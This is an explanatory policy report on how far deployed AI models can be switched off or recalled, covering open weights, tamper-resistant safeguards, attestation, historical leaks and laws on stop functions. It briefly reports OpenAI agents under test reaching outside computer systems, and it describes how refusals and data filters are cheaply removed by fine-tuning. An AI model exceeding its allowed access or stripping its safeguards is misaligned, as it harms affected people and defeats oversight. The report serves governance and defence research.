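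Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing weights doesn't let everyone use the model on a large scale, because most people can't afford the chips. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This is only partly reassuring, since such groups may be the most capable of causing serious harm.

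High memory requirements also limit large-scale use more than occasional use. Someone can keep some of the weights on a hard drive and load them as needed, which is very slow but may be enough for a few important questions. Running thousands of copies to send scam messages would take far more hardware and be easier to notice.

*The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* compares model weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, and contrasts both with uranium centrifuges. It argues that restricting access to the weights alone drives their use into places that are harder to see and govern, and recommends controlling hardware instead, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can verify. To prevent censorship, it proposes that these controls require approval from several countries and expire unless governments renew them.

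Parts of this are already practical. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates possible controls by how ready the technology is. It gives high ratings to tracking chip shipments and to monitoring or restricting chip use at data centres, and low ratings to controls built into the chips and to restrictions on consumer computers. The ratings are preliminary estimates of technical readiness only, so a high one doesn't mean that governments would agree to use the control.

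A limit on hardware also has to cover the people running the model. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips remotely. This might slow the development of future Chinese models, but it does not stop someone from running a copy of Qwen on a server in Ohio.

Restricting hardware becomes less effective over time as people learn to get the same abilities from smaller models and cheaper chips. Kryś and colleagues list distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers) among the causes. A government might successfully restrict a trillion-weight model, but a few years later a laptop could run a model that is just as capable. The government could then try to control laptops, but this would affect hundreds of millions of people who had never used the model.

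### Splitting a model across many computers

People can already get around the memory limit by splitting a model across several computers, which is called decentralised inference. A language model consists of layers, each of which processes the results of the one before. Each volunteer's computer holds a few layers and sends its results over the internet to the next computer. A trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight would just fit on 32 gaming cards with 16 GB each.

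The main drawback is delay, because every new token has to pass through all the machines in turn. If each step over the internet takes 30 milliseconds, a token that needs 32 steps takes about a second, and an answer of 650 tokens (roughly 500 words) takes more than ten minutes. Networks can be more useful than this calculation suggests, because they can serve many users at once and predict several tokens together. But they are unlikely to match a data centre, where chips exchange results far faster.

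Kryś and colleagues worry that such networks could leave no obvious place to intervene. In a true peer-to-peer network, the computers coordinate among themselves. If the police seize one, the others can find a replacement and continue. The volunteers may live in dozens of countries, and each may hold only a small part of the model.

As of 2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, but nobody had yet built a fully decentralised training system. Most networks still had some central point that a government could try to shut down, such as a server that combined the results or an organisation that assigned the work. Some newer training methods cut communication between machines by a factor of up to 500, but they don't remove the delay between layers during inference.

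Volunteers could plausibly supply the computing power for decentralised inference. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI involves very different calculations, so we can't convert that figure directly into model use. If decentralised inference becomes fast and reliable, the largest open models will be nearly as hard to stop as those that fit on a laptop.

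### Malware that uses a model

The same differences matter when criminals build a language model into malware, for instance to decide what to do next on a computer they have broken into. Malware that queries a hosted model needs internet access and usually an access key. The host can revoke the key, which immediately cuts off every infected computer that relies on it. The host's records may also help investigators find victims. Both measures also work for open-weight models, as long as the malware depends on somebody else's servers.

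Revoking access doesn't remove the malware or recover stolen files. The criminals may have a spare key, or may have written the malware to fall back on fixed instructions. Still, they have to repair their operation, which gives the people defending the infected computers some time.

Malware that runs a model on the victim's own computer doesn't need an API key that a provider could revoke. But the model takes up gigabytes of storage and a lot of processing power, which security software may notice, and many office computers can run only a small, less capable model. Criminals can avoid these problems by putting open weights on a server they control. The company that rents them the server can then shut it down, and defenders can block its address, as they do with ordinary malware.

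Attackers could also use one of the many Ollama servers that owners have left open to the internet. The owner can stop this by restricting access, but first has to notice that someone else is using the server. If the model is on the victims' own machines, defenders have to find and clean each machine separately.

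## Can protections built into the weights replace the missing off switch?

Protections built into a model's weights can make it less dangerous, but they can't replace an off switch. People can remove even the best of them, in one case for an estimated $100 or less of computing time, and none lets a developer stop a copy after discovering a problem. A developer that wants to keep that ability has to avoid handing over usable weights, for instance by encrypting them and giving the key only to approved machines. Companies already sell hardware that could support this, but the main model providers don't yet offer it through their APIs.

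Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, the developer of an open-weight model has to do safety work before release or build it into the weights. Users can leave out a separate safety classifier, but changes to what the model knows or how it responds are harder to undo. But Casper and colleagues think that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this difficult.

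Unlike an off switch, built-in protections work without anyone noticing a problem or acting on it. A model that never learned virology still lacks that knowledge if thieves steal the weights. But the developer has to foresee the danger. Leaving out virology doesn't help if people later use the model to write malware, whereas an off switch would work in either case.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

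Language models seem to learn most of their facts during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text. If a developer removes dangerous material from that text, the model can provide much less dangerous information.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained some on ordinary web text and others on a version with material related to biological weapons filtered out. To find that material, they searched every document for terms from a list based on biology papers. About 92% of the documents passed this check. The strictest filter removed all the rest, while a gentler one used a small classifier to review some of them and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

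The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On one version of that test, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with protections added after pretraining.

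Ten thousand steps sounds like a serious obstacle, but it isn't expensive. The number of calculations needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens, that comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or roughly 1/1,800 of what it took to train the model in the first place. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip and costs $50. They conclude that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100. This assumes that the person already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, and for some people either could be a bigger obstacle than the money.

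Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words, leaving out proteins from viruses. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins, so filtering became more effective as the models grew. But training the largest filtered model on the missing proteins restored its performance for about $80.

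A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, reduced this problem. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage. But they point out that someone who can look up the right passage may not need the model's help.

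Filtering training data doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without those cuts. The two did about equally well on biology tests.

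Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter. In the studies so far, removing a whole scientific field has worked better than removing a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. Hacking may be especially hard to filter, because defending computers takes much of the same knowledge as attacking them. Removing all of that knowledge would make the model much less useful to customers.

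### Stronger filters and removable modules

Several newer methods try to improve on filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. At 1.8 billion weights, their filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining to regain the missing capability as a model that had gone through unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining.

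In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used the documents that a filter removes. Every 50 steps during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of those documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and measured how much retraining the model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. With 1 billion weights, it needed 20 times as much retraining as a model protected by filtering alone. With 113 million weights, it needed three times as much, so the method seems to work better on larger models.

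However, even 20 times as much retraining is still easily affordable. It used 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text the model had originally learned from. By the formula above, one modern data-centre chip could do that much training in under a minute. The model hadn't recovered everything by then, and in longer tests it remained worse at medical questions than a model that had only been filtered.

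It is also unclear whether filters will become harder or easier to undo as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining to undo them, as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. All of these experiments used models with fewer than 7 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models are more than 100 times that size.

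Filtering training data takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead train the model so that what it learns about each sensitive field collects in a separate module, which the developer can then remove. In models of up to 5 billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. They tested retraining with only about half a million tokens, and they expect that more effort would recover some of the missing knowledge.

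A developer's filter will also miss or mislabel some documents. Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found that a related method was more robust to such mistakes than filtering.

A developer could keep part of an off switch by publishing the weights without the virology module and offering the complete model to approved laboratories through an API. If a laboratory misused the model, the developer could cut off its access to the module, though everyone would still have the published part.

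### Training a model to resist tampering

Fine-tuning can easily stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so researchers have looked for training methods that make refusals, or the effects of unlearning, harder to remove. One approach simulates tampering during training and rewards the model for remaining safe afterwards.

These defences haven't held up well. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied with harmful requests. To avoid counting broken models as dangerous, they excluded changes that lowered a model's score on a general test by more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

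Inventors of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers test the same defences, the best last for only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that the inventors train and test against a few kinds of tampering, and outsiders try others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that people can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples.

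This is a reason to be cautious about newer results. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a new method prevented a 7-billion-weight model from relearning biosecurity material. The inventors ran these tests themselves, and the result would be more convincing if an outside team tried to break the defence and failed.

Even a weak defence may be useful against accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless customer-service conversations can damage the model's refusals without meaning to. Because the company isn't trying to get around the defence, modest resistance might be enough.

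Closed models can have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes researchers who stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service. But OpenAI hosts the models its customers fine-tune, so it can delete them.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes training a model so that the public can use some of its abilities and only people with a key can use the rest. The method is still at the research stage. In an emergency, the developer could stop issuing keys, but people who already had one could keep using it with their own copy of the model.

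### Testing the model that a misuser could make

Before release, a developer can also test how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models have a wider gap between what they will do with safeguards and what they can do without them.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the most dangerous version they could. They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser, and another to solve hacking exercises.

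The altered biology model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The hacking model improved very little, and without hints it failed every attempt to break into a simulated network, as did o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the "High" level.

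Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and found it slightly better at some biology tasks. They hadn't given the other models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do, because they used fairly simple tools and didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, although the outside group SecureBio helped with some of the biology tests.

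The results of a test like this can become outdated after release, because people can connect the same weights to better tools or find better ways to train them. Comparing each new model with those already available can also miss a gradual rise in danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that several releases could each add only a little danger and together add a lot.

Pre-release testing is still valuable because the developer can respond to the results by delaying the release, filtering more data or keeping the model behind an API. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could also run a trial period in which customers fine-tune the model through an API with few restrictions, to see what people try to do with it. As of early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

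### Marks that help people trace copies

A developer can put an identifying mark in the weights before release. The mark might be an unusual response to a secret prompt or a faint pattern in the weights' values. If a suspicious model appears online, the developer can check it for the mark. Researchers can also compare two unmarked models statistically to judge whether one came from the other. They have used such comparisons to reconstruct family trees of published models.

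Other marks go into the text or images that a model produces. Some of these depend on the software that turns the model's calculations into words, so a person running the model privately can avoid them by using different software. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can also forge marks in AI-generated content, so a mark doesn't prove where the content came from.

In an emergency, these methods could help a hosting site recognise derivatives, or help a cloud company identify which model a customer was running. The site or company would still have to remove the model.

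### Letting a customer run a model without handing it over

Some customers want to run a model on their own machines, perhaps to keep their data private, but the developer wants to keep control of the weights. The most practical compromise is to encrypt the weights and use attestation, in which a computer proves what software it is running.

The customer receives the model's weights as an encrypted file. The customer's computer has a protected area that even its owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. When the model starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in this area and signs a report of it with a secret built into the chip. The developer checks the signature, confirms that the software is an approved version, and sends the decryption key. The computer then decrypts the weights only inside the protected area.

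Much of the equipment is already on sale. Ansari lists protected computing services from Google and Amazon, and protected modes on Nvidia's H100 and B200 AI chips. But none of the four providers in the survey lets customers use attestation through its model API. Ansari expects they could add it within two or three years and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. Tse and colleagues are more cautious about encrypting weights and managing the keys on AI chips, which nobody has yet demonstrated with the largest models. These assessments are compatible because a cloud company can sell protected machines before any developer trusts them with its most valuable weights.

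| Method | State of development | What the developer could do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with attestation | Hardware on sale; not yet demonstrated with the largest models | Refuse the key the next time a machine asks for it |
| Expiring licence | Common in ordinary software; needs protected hardware to be reliable for weights | Stop renewing it, so that each copy stops when its licence runs out |
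| Model split between customer and developer | Research | Turn off its own part immediately |
| Calculation on encrypted data | Research on small models | Stop encrypting the customer's questions |

Attestation alone doesn't stop a running model, because a machine that already has the key can keep running until it restarts, which might be months later. An expiring licence solves this by having the approved software erase the key on a set date unless the developer renews the licence. On an ordinary computer, the owner could replace the software with a version that ignores the date. Attestation lets the developer check that this hasn't happened before sending the key.

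The length of the licence determines how fast the developer can stop every copy. Suppose each licence lasts L days and renewal dates are spread evenly across customers. If the developer stops renewing licences, the share of copies still running after t days is 1 − t/L, so the average copy runs for another L/2 days. With a one-day licence, the average copy stops after 12 hours and the last within a day. With a 30-day licence, the average is 15 days.

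A short licence gives the developer more control, but customers lose the model sooner if the renewal system breaks down. On an air-gapped network, somebody would have to carry each renewal in by hand, so the customer would probably want a licence lasting months. A military customer that already worries about a remote kill switch might refuse an expiring licence altogether.

The developer could instead keep some of the model's layers on its own servers and give the customer the rest. The model would then stop working as soon as the developer turned off the layers it kept. This slows the model down, though, as decentralised inference does. The customer might also be able to work out the missing layers by studying what goes in and comes out. Casper and colleagues report that researchers can easily do this when the hidden part is small, but don't know how much harder it gets with larger models.

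Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could give customers an encrypted model that only works on encrypted questions, and require them to send each question to the developer's API for encryption. The developer could then stop the model by refusing to encrypt any more questions. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

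Encryption, licences and split models all depend on keeping at least some of the weights secret. If one customer extracts a complete, working copy and publishes it, the developer has no more control over that copy than if it had released the model openly.

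## Are small research deployments easier to contain?

A small research deployment is usually the easiest to switch off, because a few people run it on a few machines and little else depends on it. But if the researchers have shared the weights, they can't recall them any more than a large company could. In the best-known cases, from 2022 and 2023, somebody closed a website or blocked a download page fairly quickly, but the model or the means of rebuilding it stayed available.

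### Few machines and few users

Suppose a university group runs a model on two servers for an experiment with 30 volunteers. The student who started the program can stop it in seconds and then delete every copy of the weights. A colleague can confirm the deletion by checking both servers. The group knows all its users and can email them. The main consequence of the shutdown is a late paper.

The group also avoids most of the work that took the Pentagon seven months. Nobody needs a replacement model, because no claims department or targeting system depends on one that has been running for a week.

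### Nobody on call

All of this depends on somebody noticing the problem and knowing what to do. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to set up dedicated response teams, modelled on security operations centres, which typically work around the clock. A university group can rarely do this. If a team of eight wanted one person watching its model at all times, each member would have to cover 21 hours a week. A fault that appears on Friday evening will probably not be dealt with until Monday.

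The group may also keep few records of what users typed, so it may not be able to tell whether anyone misused the model or whom to warn. Once the paper is out, the group has little reason to keep the demonstration up to date. The student who set it up may graduate without giving anyone else the password. Someone who finds a fault two years later may report it to an email address that nobody reads.

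A research demonstration on rented machines sometimes goes offline unintentionally when the group stops paying for them, but one on a university's own server can run for years without anyone deciding to keep it.

There is very little evidence on how common these problems are in universities. The surveys of open Ollama servers show that many people maintain their own models poorly, but they are not surveys of laboratories. The well-documented withdrawals involve models that attracted a lot of attention. A forgotten demonstration that never made the news could be much harder to stop, or it could be harmless because nobody uses it.

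### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board where many users express racist and antisemitic views. The Gradient (2022) reports that his bots posed as people on the board and wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. He released a video about the experiment on 3 June 2022, and also put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

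The bots were easy to stop because Kilcher controlled them, and he said that 4chan had also blocked him. The model was harder to contain. Hugging Face had disabled the tool that lets visitors try a model in their browser, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first defended keeping the download, arguing in KCramer's thread *Decision to Post* that researchers could learn from the model. After more objections, the company rushed out a feature for restricting downloads, and soon afterwards it blocked downloads of the model completely.

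The block later became indefinite. In *Conditions for availability*, another discussion on the site, a staff member explained that the company could not find a licence or access rule that would ensure people used the model only for research.

By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times and uploaded copies to the Internet Archive. The blocked page still listed the hashes of the model files, so anyone could check that a copy from elsewhere was genuine.

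Kilcher argued that the release made little difference, because people could do the same things with GPT-2 or GPT-J. The Gradient replied that he had saved a would-be harasser the trouble of training a model, and that he could have asked researchers to email him for access. He had already done this with his logs of the bots' conversations. Those logs show that a tiny project can keep good records of its own deployment, but they don't cover what other people did with the 1,400 downloads.

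### Galactica

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, and a public website for trying it. Scientists soon found that it cited nonexistent papers and credited them to real authors. It also returned nothing for searches such as "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters, according to Vice. Meta took the website down on 17 November, after three days (VentureBeat, 2023).

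Meta described this as pausing the demonstration and said that researchers could still use the models. The next day, Hugging Face (2022) disabled its own tool for trying the largest version but left the model's page up. In July 2026, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page on Hugging Face still offered that version and showed 701 downloads in the previous month. Other researchers have also built models on Galactica, such as *LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B*, a 2024 chemistry model from OSU NLP.

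Galactica is not an example of a failed recall, because Meta never tried to withdraw the weights. Closing only the website was a reasonable response to the model's invented references. Students may trust what they read on a public site, while someone who downloads a 120-billion-parameter model probably knows about the fault. Closing the website would have achieved little if Galactica had been able to design a weapon.

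### Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a cheap way to make a language model follow instructions. A Stanford team of five students and three faculty members used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on these examples for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the students preferred the fine-tuned model 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times.

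Alpaca's developers had thought about misuse. One of them, Percy Liang, had helped organise a public statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. Alpaca's online demo, which opened on 13 March 2023, had a content filter and put a hidden statistical mark in the model's answers. The team closed the demo eight days later because of hosting costs and weaknesses in the filter.

The team still controlled the original Alpaca model because it had not published the weights at launch. But it had published the training data and the recipe, so other people could make their own versions. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that within three weeks of the launch, more than 2,400 people had made their own copies of the code on GitHub. A Stanford graduate had also released a version called Alpaca-LoRA, which had its own public demonstration and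 could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card.

Taori and colleagues had acknowledged that people could avoid the filter and the watermark by training their own models. They judged that the research benefits outweighed this risk. Closing the demonstration saved money and stopped Stanford from serving bad answers, but it had no effect on Alpaca-LoRA.

### How LLaMA became an open model

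Following the Alpaca recipe required LLaMA's weights, which Meta had intended only for approved researchers. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, invited people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories to apply. Meta would decide case by case and allow only noncommercial research. Successful applicants could download the complete weights for models in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters.

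A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how quickly it spread. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to LLaMA's official GitHub page. The link led to a torrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. A torrent has no central server to shut down, so the file stays available as long as somebody with a copy keeps sharing it.

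Meta did not deny the leak. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness.

Meanwhile, Meta asked websites to remove copies. Hugging Face took down several after a request on 6 March. Meta also objected to a LLaMA demonstration someone had built on the site, according to a staff member's notice (osanseviero, *Report*). On 20 March, a company acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project with a program that downloaded the weights. By the next day, GitHub had applied the notice to the project and all users' copies of it, 403 in total.

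GitHub and Hugging Face acted quickly once Meta complained, without waiting for a court to decide whether copyright protects model weights, which is still uncertain. But the GitHub notice came 17 days after the leak, and GitHub's takedown removed only a convenient way to download the weights. Neither website could stop the torrent or delete the files on people's computers.

Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". People who followed the rules still had to apply for access, while people who ignored them could download it immediately.

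In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to track copies of the model. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or on its own machines. Either arrangement would have let Meta cut off researchers' access without having to find copies of the model.

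The senators worried about fraud, malware and harassment, but the examples they had after three months were fairly mild, such as people using LLaMA to write messages on the dating app Tinder. They also accepted that open models can help outsiders find and fix faults. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, with downloadable weights and a licence that allowed many commercial uses. So less than five months after LLaMA's release, Meta had stopped trying to keep its main language models within the research community.

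### Why vetting is weaker than it looks

An approval process that hands out full copies fails if a single recipient leaks one. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the owner vets people so well that only one in a thousand would leak the weights, the chance of a leak is about 1% with 10 recipients, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Sharing weights with two trusted laboratories is therefore much less risky than accepting applications from researchers around the world. The percentages are illustrative and leave out theft by people who break into a recipient's computer.

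### Access rules for sensitive research models

The owner of a sensitive model can choose how much to give researchers, and this decides what it can take back later.

| Access rule | What the researcher receives | What the owner can stop later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download | The weights, after logging in and accepting conditions | New downloads | People can lie about their purpose or find a copy elsewhere |
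| Weights for vetted users | The weights, after the owner checks who they are and what they plan to do | New approvals | One leak is enough |
| API for vetted users | The model's answers | All use | Researchers can't study or change the model's internal workings |
| Researchers' code on the owner's servers | The results of their experiments | All use | The owner has to provide machines and check what leaves them |

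Medicine has used vetting for years to protect patients' data. During the argument over GPT-4chan, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, proposed doing the same for models. Applicants for medical data describe their research and sign an agreement before they receive it, and those who want to use MIMIC, a collection of medical records, also have to pass a course in research ethics. Such vetting probably discourages careless people more than dishonest ones.

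Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers make a model more widely available only as they gather evidence that they can manage its risks.

Researchers have more freedom when the owner runs their code on its servers than when they use an ordinary API. A researcher could send a program that examines the model's internal calculations or fine-tunes a temporary copy, and receive only the results. The owner has to keep the program from copying out the weights, for instance by cutting off its internet access and limiting the size of the results. The smallest LLaMA model takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. With a limit of 10 MB a day per researcher, one researcher working alone would need almost four years to copy it.

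In biology, an owner can sometimes share a model's predictions without sharing the model, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2's coronavirus predictions. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested in 2026 could let approved virologists use more of a model than the public can, but they are still experimental. There is little public evidence on how well restricted access to biological models works over several years.

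### Research systems inside large laboratories

The models that a leading AI company tests internally are also research deployments, since only its own staff use them, but they are not small. The company may run many agents at once across a large data centre, and its engineers may depend on them for their daily work, as customers do in an enterprise-embedded deployment. Some laws also exempt research systems, so a regulator may not know that a particular system exists.

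Such a company is better placed than a university group to stop a model, because it holds the weights, runs or rents the machines under its own account, and can afford to have people on call at night. But the harm may spread beyond its own machines. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached computer systems outside the company. Shutting down agents doesn't undo changes they have made to other people's machines.

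## What does the law require in each deployment mode?

As of December 2026, very few laws require anyone to be able to switch off a deployed AI system. The clearest requirement, in the European Union's AI Act, covers only high-risk uses and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Laws already in force mostly let an authority order a company to withdraw a system, or they require companies to report accidents. These laws work best on API-only services, because their operators can comply. They can do little about weights already downloaded, and they mostly don't cover university research.

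Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop a system or service in only seven: two from China, two from Korea, and one each from the EU, California and Vietnam. Perez, a law professor, argues that many rules assume a system can be stopped but don't require anyone to build that ability. The legal texts mostly support this, though the EU's is a partial exception.

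### Whom the EU's AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, not by how the developer released them. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. High-risk uses include hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. A language model is part of a high-risk system only when it is used for one of these purposes, such as ranking job applicants. The high-risk rules therefore apply mainly to company-embedded systems. Separate rules cover developers of general-purpose models, whether they offer an API or publish the weights.

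Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Regulators' powers are in other chapters, so those powers took effect on time.

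| Duty or power | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and safety duties (Articles 53 and 55) | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Orders to correct, withdraw or recall a system (Articles 75 to 83) | Companies that supply AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
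| Ban on systems without safeguards against certain sexual images (Article 5) | Providers, with a separate ban on misuse by deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Stop function, corrective action and suspension of use (Articles 14, 20 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| The same three duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

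High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act might therefore never require a stop function in a recruitment tool launched in November 2027. The exemption could also lead a company to put off a major fix that would bring its old system under the Act.

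The Act exempts systems and models that people develop and use solely for scientific research, along with most testing before release. The duties in the table usually don't apply to a university experiment. How the Act applies is less clear when a company's engineers use an unreleased model in their daily work. Ansari reports that the Act covers such internal deployments with only narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out how the duties would work in practice.

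The Act also exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, except high-risk systems and those that fall under its bans or transparency rules (wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). A high-risk medical product that contains a free model therefore gets no exemption. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists three narrower exemptions, for some suppliers and general-purpose models. None of the four exemptions removes the Commission's power to seek a model's withdrawal. An open-weight model with a restrictive licence, such as Meta's, may not count as open source.

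### Keeping the ability to stop

Providers of high-risk systems will have to let human overseers interrupt a system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Perez counts this as a binding duty to build in a stop, and it is the strongest counterexample to Perez's argument.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider has to make interruption possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the customer to put in place. A provider could therefore argue that instructions for disconnecting the system are enough. The Act also doesn't define a safe state, and stopping an agent immediately may not be safe if it is halfway through moving patient records.

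This duty suits enterprise-embedded systems because the customer's staff can stop their own copy, or stop sending requests to a copy that someone else runs. The model keeps running for other customers, and no public authority can use the stop function. When a company builds a high-risk product on downloaded weights, that company, not the developer who published the weights, has to supply the stop function.

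South Korea has a better example of the gap that Perez describes. Under a 2020 law, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to shut down a service to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so a company that never built one might cite that as good cause.

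California's legislature tried to close this gap in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability in some circumstances.

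Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to limit the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control after open-source developers objected to a wider one. They said they couldn't shut down copies of open-weight models on other people's machines, so a wider duty would in effect ban them from publishing weights. The limit made the duty possible to meet, but it also left out the copies that are hardest to contain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings.

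A year later, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they would respond to a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and its current version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a shutdown function, though a sensible response plan would include a way to turn the model off. Perez observes that neither law gives an official the power to interrupt a model.

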